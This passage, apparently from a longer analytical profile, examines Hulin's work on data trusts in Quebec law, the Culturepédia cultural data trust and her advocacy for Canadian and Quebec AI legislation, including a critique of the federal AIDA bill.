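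Hulin has a reasonable answer on legal protection, because her trust operates within privacy law and still requires consent. When interests conflict, she says, the trustee follows the trust's purpose. This tells the trustee what to do, but the conflict then arises earlier, when someone writes the deed. She agrees with the criticism about supervision and asks for a public body to supervise the trust.

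Albert-Rochette and colleagues would rather place a duty of loyalty directly on the platforms. This would require no new trustee, and users would not have to join anything. They admit that platforms would have to overhaul their business and would resist. Such a duty would also do little for the lung patients, who want researchers to use their records more.

### The argument after 2021

Hulin made the case again in 2022, in the *Revue internationale de droit économique*. She still argues that the trustee is an unselfish administrator, and that this suits personal data better than ownership does. But she now starts from the growing number of data-sharing projects in Quebec, including in health, for which privacy law had no specific rules. She is also more confident. She argues that the trust ultimately restores people's control over the use of their data, and she counts supervision among its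 strengths, although she still thinks that private law needs some adjustment. The 2021 article gives reasons for caution about both control and supervision.

In a 2025 article on the social function of personal information, which Hulin (2026) lists in her CV, she takes up the broader subject of how privacy law itself is changing. The law used to treat personal information only as a matter of individual rights. Because researchers use it more and more, the law now also treats it as something that can serve the general interest, and Hulin describes privacy and the reuse of data as complementary. In 2021 she had looked to private law to make up for the failings of privacy law. She now finds that privacy law has begun to allow for collective uses, but has not yet met the greater expectations of trust and public acceptance that come with them.

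She also questions whether the law reflects how deep people's relationship with their own information is. This bears on her earlier answer about property, because such a close relationship would make it harder to separate a right over personal data from its exercise and let a trustee exercise it.

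## Data trusts in practice and advice on AI law

While writing the 2021 article, Hulin was advising TIESS, the social-economy organisation, on whether non-profits and cooperatives could pool their data in a social trust. Her CV lists her as a co-researcher and adviser on two grants for this work. Quebec's economy ministry gave 272,000 Canadian dollars for 2020-2021, and the Data Trusts Initiative at the University of Cambridge gave 26,000 in 2021.

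### From research to a model deed

TIESS started with two reviews of the subject by Jessica Leblanc, who worked there. Hulin sat on the committee that followed both as they were written. Leblanc (2021), in *Definition and Implementation of Data Trusts in Quebec Civil Law*, also looked at alternatives to a trust, including MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative that holds personal data, mainly for health research. People who upload their data become members, take part in the cooperative's decisions and choose which research projects to join. In a social trust, patients have no such say unless the deed gives it to them.

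Leblanc (2021), in *Gouvernance des données*, then asked what stops organisations from pooling data. One obstacle is that the public distrusts anyone who collects it. Organisations also worry about competitors, their reputation and people's privacy, and some lack the technical skills. A trust can help with public distrust because trustees are accountable, but it can't supply the skills.

In 2024 TIESS published eight guides and tools, with Hulin as a scientific contributor. They include seven questions to ask before creating a data trust, exercises for drafting a deed as a group, and a guide to business models, which Hulin had called an unsolved problem three years earlier. They also include a model deed, the *Gabarit d'acte de fiducie*, which TIESS had ready by December 2023. It takes a group through the main choices: who creates the trust and why, which data it covers, who administers it,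 how people can take part and how long it lasts.

The model deed also has a section on who supervises the trustees. Quebec has no outside supervisor for social trusts, so each group has to arrange its own supervision. It can appoint somebody in the deed, but that person will have no public powers, and the trust will have to pay them or find a volunteer.

### Culturepédia, a trust for cultural data

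Hulin's longest practical work was on Culturepédia, a social trust for data about the arts. It was set up by Culture pour tous, a Quebec non-profit that runs the Journées de la culture, an annual province-wide weekend of arts events. According to Culture pour tous' *Culturepedia*, the organisation brought cultural groups together in 2017 to discuss how to pay for their move to digital tools, and began work on sharing data in 2018. It then turned to TIESS for research on social trusts. Hulin began helping to design a prototype in August 2021.

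The trust opened to the public on 8 February 2023. Culture pour tous' *Lancement de Culturepédia* (2023) presents it as the first cultural data trust for organisations in Quebec, Acadia and the rest of French-speaking Canada. The founders wanted to make French-language culture easier to find online, and to let cultural organisations analyse their combined data and take back control of it. Five partners helped: TIESS, the FCCF (a federation of French-Canadian cultural groups), Synapse C (a data organisation), La Vitrine (an events listing) and Les Arts et la Ville (a network for culture in towns). The first five trustees came from Culture pour tous and four of these partners, and included Leblanc from TIESS.

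Most of the data came from Culture pour tous's own activities. Culture pour tous' *Rapport d'activités 2023 • 2024* (2024) lists three collections:

- descriptions of Journées de la culture events from 2014, 2019, 2022 and 2023, which the team combined with open map data to show where activity was concentrated;
- a survey of people who attended the 2023 events, carried out with 50 of the organisations that hosted them;
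- a national survey of people aged 15 to 24, from 8 November to 10 December 2023, which went with a publicity campaign about young people and culture.

The survey of young people drew 292 replies. Culture pour tous used it to question alarmist claims that young people are losing interest in culture. But it had advertised the survey on Instagram and TikTok, with help from the campaign's celebrity sponsors and partner organisations. The people who answered were therefore probably more interested in culture than most, and the trust could not correct for that, even if it made the data easier to manage.

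None of this data is as sensitive as a medical record. Event listings are not about private individuals, and the survey respondents chose to answer questions written for the purpose. Culturepédia therefore does little to settle whether rights over personal data can enter a trust, but it shows that organisations could agree on a deed, appoint trustees and put some data under their care.

Hulin became a trustee in June 2024, at the start of the second phase. Culture pour tous' *Rapport d'activités 2024 • 2025* (2025) lists the other four trustees as the heads of Culture pour tous, the FCCF, La Vitrine and Culture Côte-Nord, a regional arts body. Hulin was the only trustee from a university. Culture pour tous had created the trust, and its chief executive was helping to run it. Hulin could therefore act as the independent trustee that her 2021 article relied on, although she had also helped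 to design the trust.

The trustees have many documents to guide them. The first phase produced a founding deed, contracts by which organisations transfer their data, a sharing form for members of the public and an ethical framework of 11 principles. The second phase added a new formal deed, a handbook for trustees, a report on data governance and a template for special resolutions, so that trustees can vote without meeting. The team also chose an open licence for its public releases, which lets anyone reuse the material if they credit the source. Once data are released under this licence, the trustees can no longer choose who uses them, so their important decision is what to release.

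An advisory committee supports the trustees. In 2024-25 its members came from Synapse C, the research centre Artenso, an engineering school, Quebec's national library and elsewhere. Two worked for Culture pour tous and the FCCF, whose heads were trustees. Such a committee can improve decisions, but it is not an outside supervisor.

Two federal bodies, Canadian Heritage and the Canada Council for the Arts, paid for both phases. The people who built Culturepédia included product designers, a software developer, a project facilitator, survey researchers and a lawyer. That is a lot of professional work for data that are only modestly sensitive, and a trust over health records would need more, especially for security. Culture pour tous lists no income from the data, but the 2025 report mentions preparations for sharing resources and planning for a version 3.0.

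Other organisations joined slowly, and the second phase put much of its effort into helping them. Each participant in the 2025 group was to get 35 hours of individual support over a year, plus workshops, to learn how to use data and measure the social effects of its work. The group had eight places, one shared by two playwrights' organisations. The Opéra de Montréal and the town of Beloeil took part, but so did Culture pour tous and the FCCF, which were already running the trust. Leblanc seems to have been right about missing skills, since organisations need to know how to use their data as well as have the safe place for it that a deed provides.

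It is unclear whether Culturepédia still operates. Culture pour tous dates the project "2020 to 2025" on its website, while Hulin's CV lists her as a trustee from June 2024 to June 2026. Both could be correct, because a trust can outlast the grants that paid to build it. Some of the work survives in Culture pour tous' internal policy, the *Data Governance and Use of Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which takes its terms from the framework for Culturepédia's first phase.

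### Antibiotics in animals and the national library

In other projects, Hulin advised on which legal form to use, and a trust was only one option. From October 2021 to March 2023, she worked with the Université de Montréal's veterinary faculty, which Quebec's agriculture ministry had asked to develop a way to monitor antibiotic use in animals. Such monitoring requires people to share records they may prefer to keep private, since the records can show how a particular farm or clinic works.

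Hulin helped to draft a data-sharing agreement. With Alexia Argolas, a researcher at the university, she wrote a report dated 15 March 2022 on the possible legal models. Argolas examined whether a trust would suit the project, or whether the project could use the Civil Code's rules on administering other people's property without creating a trust. The CV lists the agreement and the report but no trust. A contract is quicker to set up than a trust and may be enough when a few institutions already know each other.

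From spring to autumn 2025, Hulin gave legal advice to Quebec's national library and archives, BAnQ, on a possible platform for the cultural and government data that BAnQ holds. The work stemmed from a recommendation by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises the province on innovation, to create a bank of cultural data. According to BAnQ, the Conseil had named it as the ideal institution to lead the project. BAnQ then led a feasibility study with a consortium of digital and cultural professionals.

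The study examined whether people wanted the platform and whether it could work, so it has no findings yet on use. BAnQ has advantages that Culturepédia lacked, since it is a permanent public institution and already has a large collection. For the same reason, it has less need of a trust, unless other organisations add their own data and want a say in how BAnQ uses that data.

Hulin's other clients also had several legal forms to choose from. In autumn 2021 she sat on a working group for Occitanie Data, a data-sharing project in the south of France. The project became Ekitia, a public interest group (a French legal person that brings public and private partners together). In 2022 she gave legal advice to a Quebec research centre on pooling data from video game and visual effects companies, as part of a two-year, 900,000-dollar project. Of these projects, the CV records a working data trust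 only for Culturepédia.

### The case for an AI law

A data trust can set conditions only for developers who need its data, but a statute can bind the rest. Hulin was arguing for legislation by April 2021, when the European Commission proposed an AI Act that included standards for the data used to train high-risk systems. In the title of a blog post that month, Hulin called legal rules on data governance a *sine qua non* for regulating AI under the proposal.

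On 27 September 2023 Hulin and Castets-Renard published two articles on Canadian law in the magazine Policy Options. In the one on whether Canada needs an AI law, they first note that existing law already applies to AI. Privacy law covers personal data, for instance, and the Criminal Code can cover some deepfakes. But these rules are scattered across many branches of law, some federal and some provincial. When an AI system causes harm, a victim will struggle to show who is responsible, because so many people may have helped design, train, adapt and deploy it.

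Hulin and Castets-Renard argue that constitutional rights do not fill the gap. People cannot invoke the Canadian Charter against a private company, although they can invoke Quebec's charter. They may also be unable to prove that an opaque system discriminated against them, and a court that finds in their favour often cannot undo the harm. Hulin and Castets-Renard therefore want a dedicated law that sets duties in advance, from a system's design and training to its final use.

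One of their examples gives less support to the case for a special law on AI. A Quebec school services centre had used an algorithm to detect pupils at risk of dropping out, and the province's privacy regulator criticised the centre for breaking new provisions of the law on public bodies. The regulator was therefore able to identify a problem with AI under a general privacy law. The case for a special law is stronger where no regulator is responsible, or where the harm has little to do with personal data.

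The companion article in Policy Options examines the federal government's attempt at such a law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the third part of Bill C-27. AIDA would have made companies identify "high-impact" systems and reduce the risks of harm and biased results. Companies that failed to do so would have faced fines of up to 25 million dollars or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

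Hulin and Castets-Renard welcomed the attempt but found several faults. AIDA would have exempted the federal government's own institutions. It left the meaning of "high-impact" largely to later regulations, which gave ministers a great deal of power. Hulin and Castets-Renard wanted the law itself to include the useful criteria that the government had published in a separate document in March 2023. They also wanted the law to consider the role of companies that deploy a system, because users can adapt a model like ChatGPT to purposes its designer never intended. They urged Ottawa and the provinces to talk to each other and called for a public debate not limited to experts.

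They conceded that AIDA's vagueness would make it more flexible than the European Union's fixed list of high-risk uses. The two articles are in some tension on timing. If a law is urgently needed, a long debate and negotiations with the provinces would prolong the wait, and the authors already expected the detailed rules to take at least two years after adoption.

### What Canada and Quebec did

Others pressed Parliament to act quickly. In testimony to a parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, Jennifer Quaid, a law professor who wrote for the same series, said that Canada was late and that companies would not put the public interest first without legislation. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, urged members not to abandon AIDA, saying Canadians needed a working law immediately.

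Some of AIDA's opponents accepted the need for a law but wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and start again after proper consultation, which is close to Hulin's complaint about public debate. Others feared that early rules would soon be out of date and would hold Canadian companies back while American ones went ahead. Hulin and Castets-Renard answer part of this second objection by arguing that courts act too late. They say little about what compliance would cost a small company, or whether a Canadian law could influence models built abroad.

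Bill C-27, which contained AIDA, died without a final vote when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. The next government appointed a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits. Solomon later set up an expert group to work on a new national AI strategy. On 1 December 2025, a House of Commons committee was still studying how to regulate AI (Chambre des communes, *Témoignages*, 2025). Fekete, Hodgett and colleagues wrote in *Trouver le juste équilibre* (March 2026) that Canada had no overall AI framework and relied on general laws and rules for particular sectors. Hulin and Castets-Renard had described much the same situation in 2023.

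Quebec took a separate route when its government asked the Conseil de l'innovation to propose ways of regulating AI. The Conseil set up thematic working groups, and Hulin led the one on governance with Sophie Larivière-Mantha of Quebec's professional order of engineers. They presented their work at a public forum on 2 November 2023, and the Conseil published their dossier in February 2024. Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024) lists the people consulted, who included academics, a standards official, the co-founder of an AI company and a director at the financial regulator. Castets-Renard was also on the list.

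Hulin also contributed to the Conseil's main report, *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), published the same month. Its central recommendation was that Quebec pass a framework law on AI. This matches what she and Castets-Renard had asked of Ottawa, though many people shaped the report's recommendations.

Quebec had not passed such a law by the end of 2025. The Conseil's idea for a cultural data bank had got further, as the BAnQ study shows. Quebec's privacy reform did introduce a narrower rule. Since September 2023, a business that uses personal information to make a fully automated decision has had to tell the person concerned and, on request, explain the main reasons for the decision. The person can also present their case to an employee who can review it.
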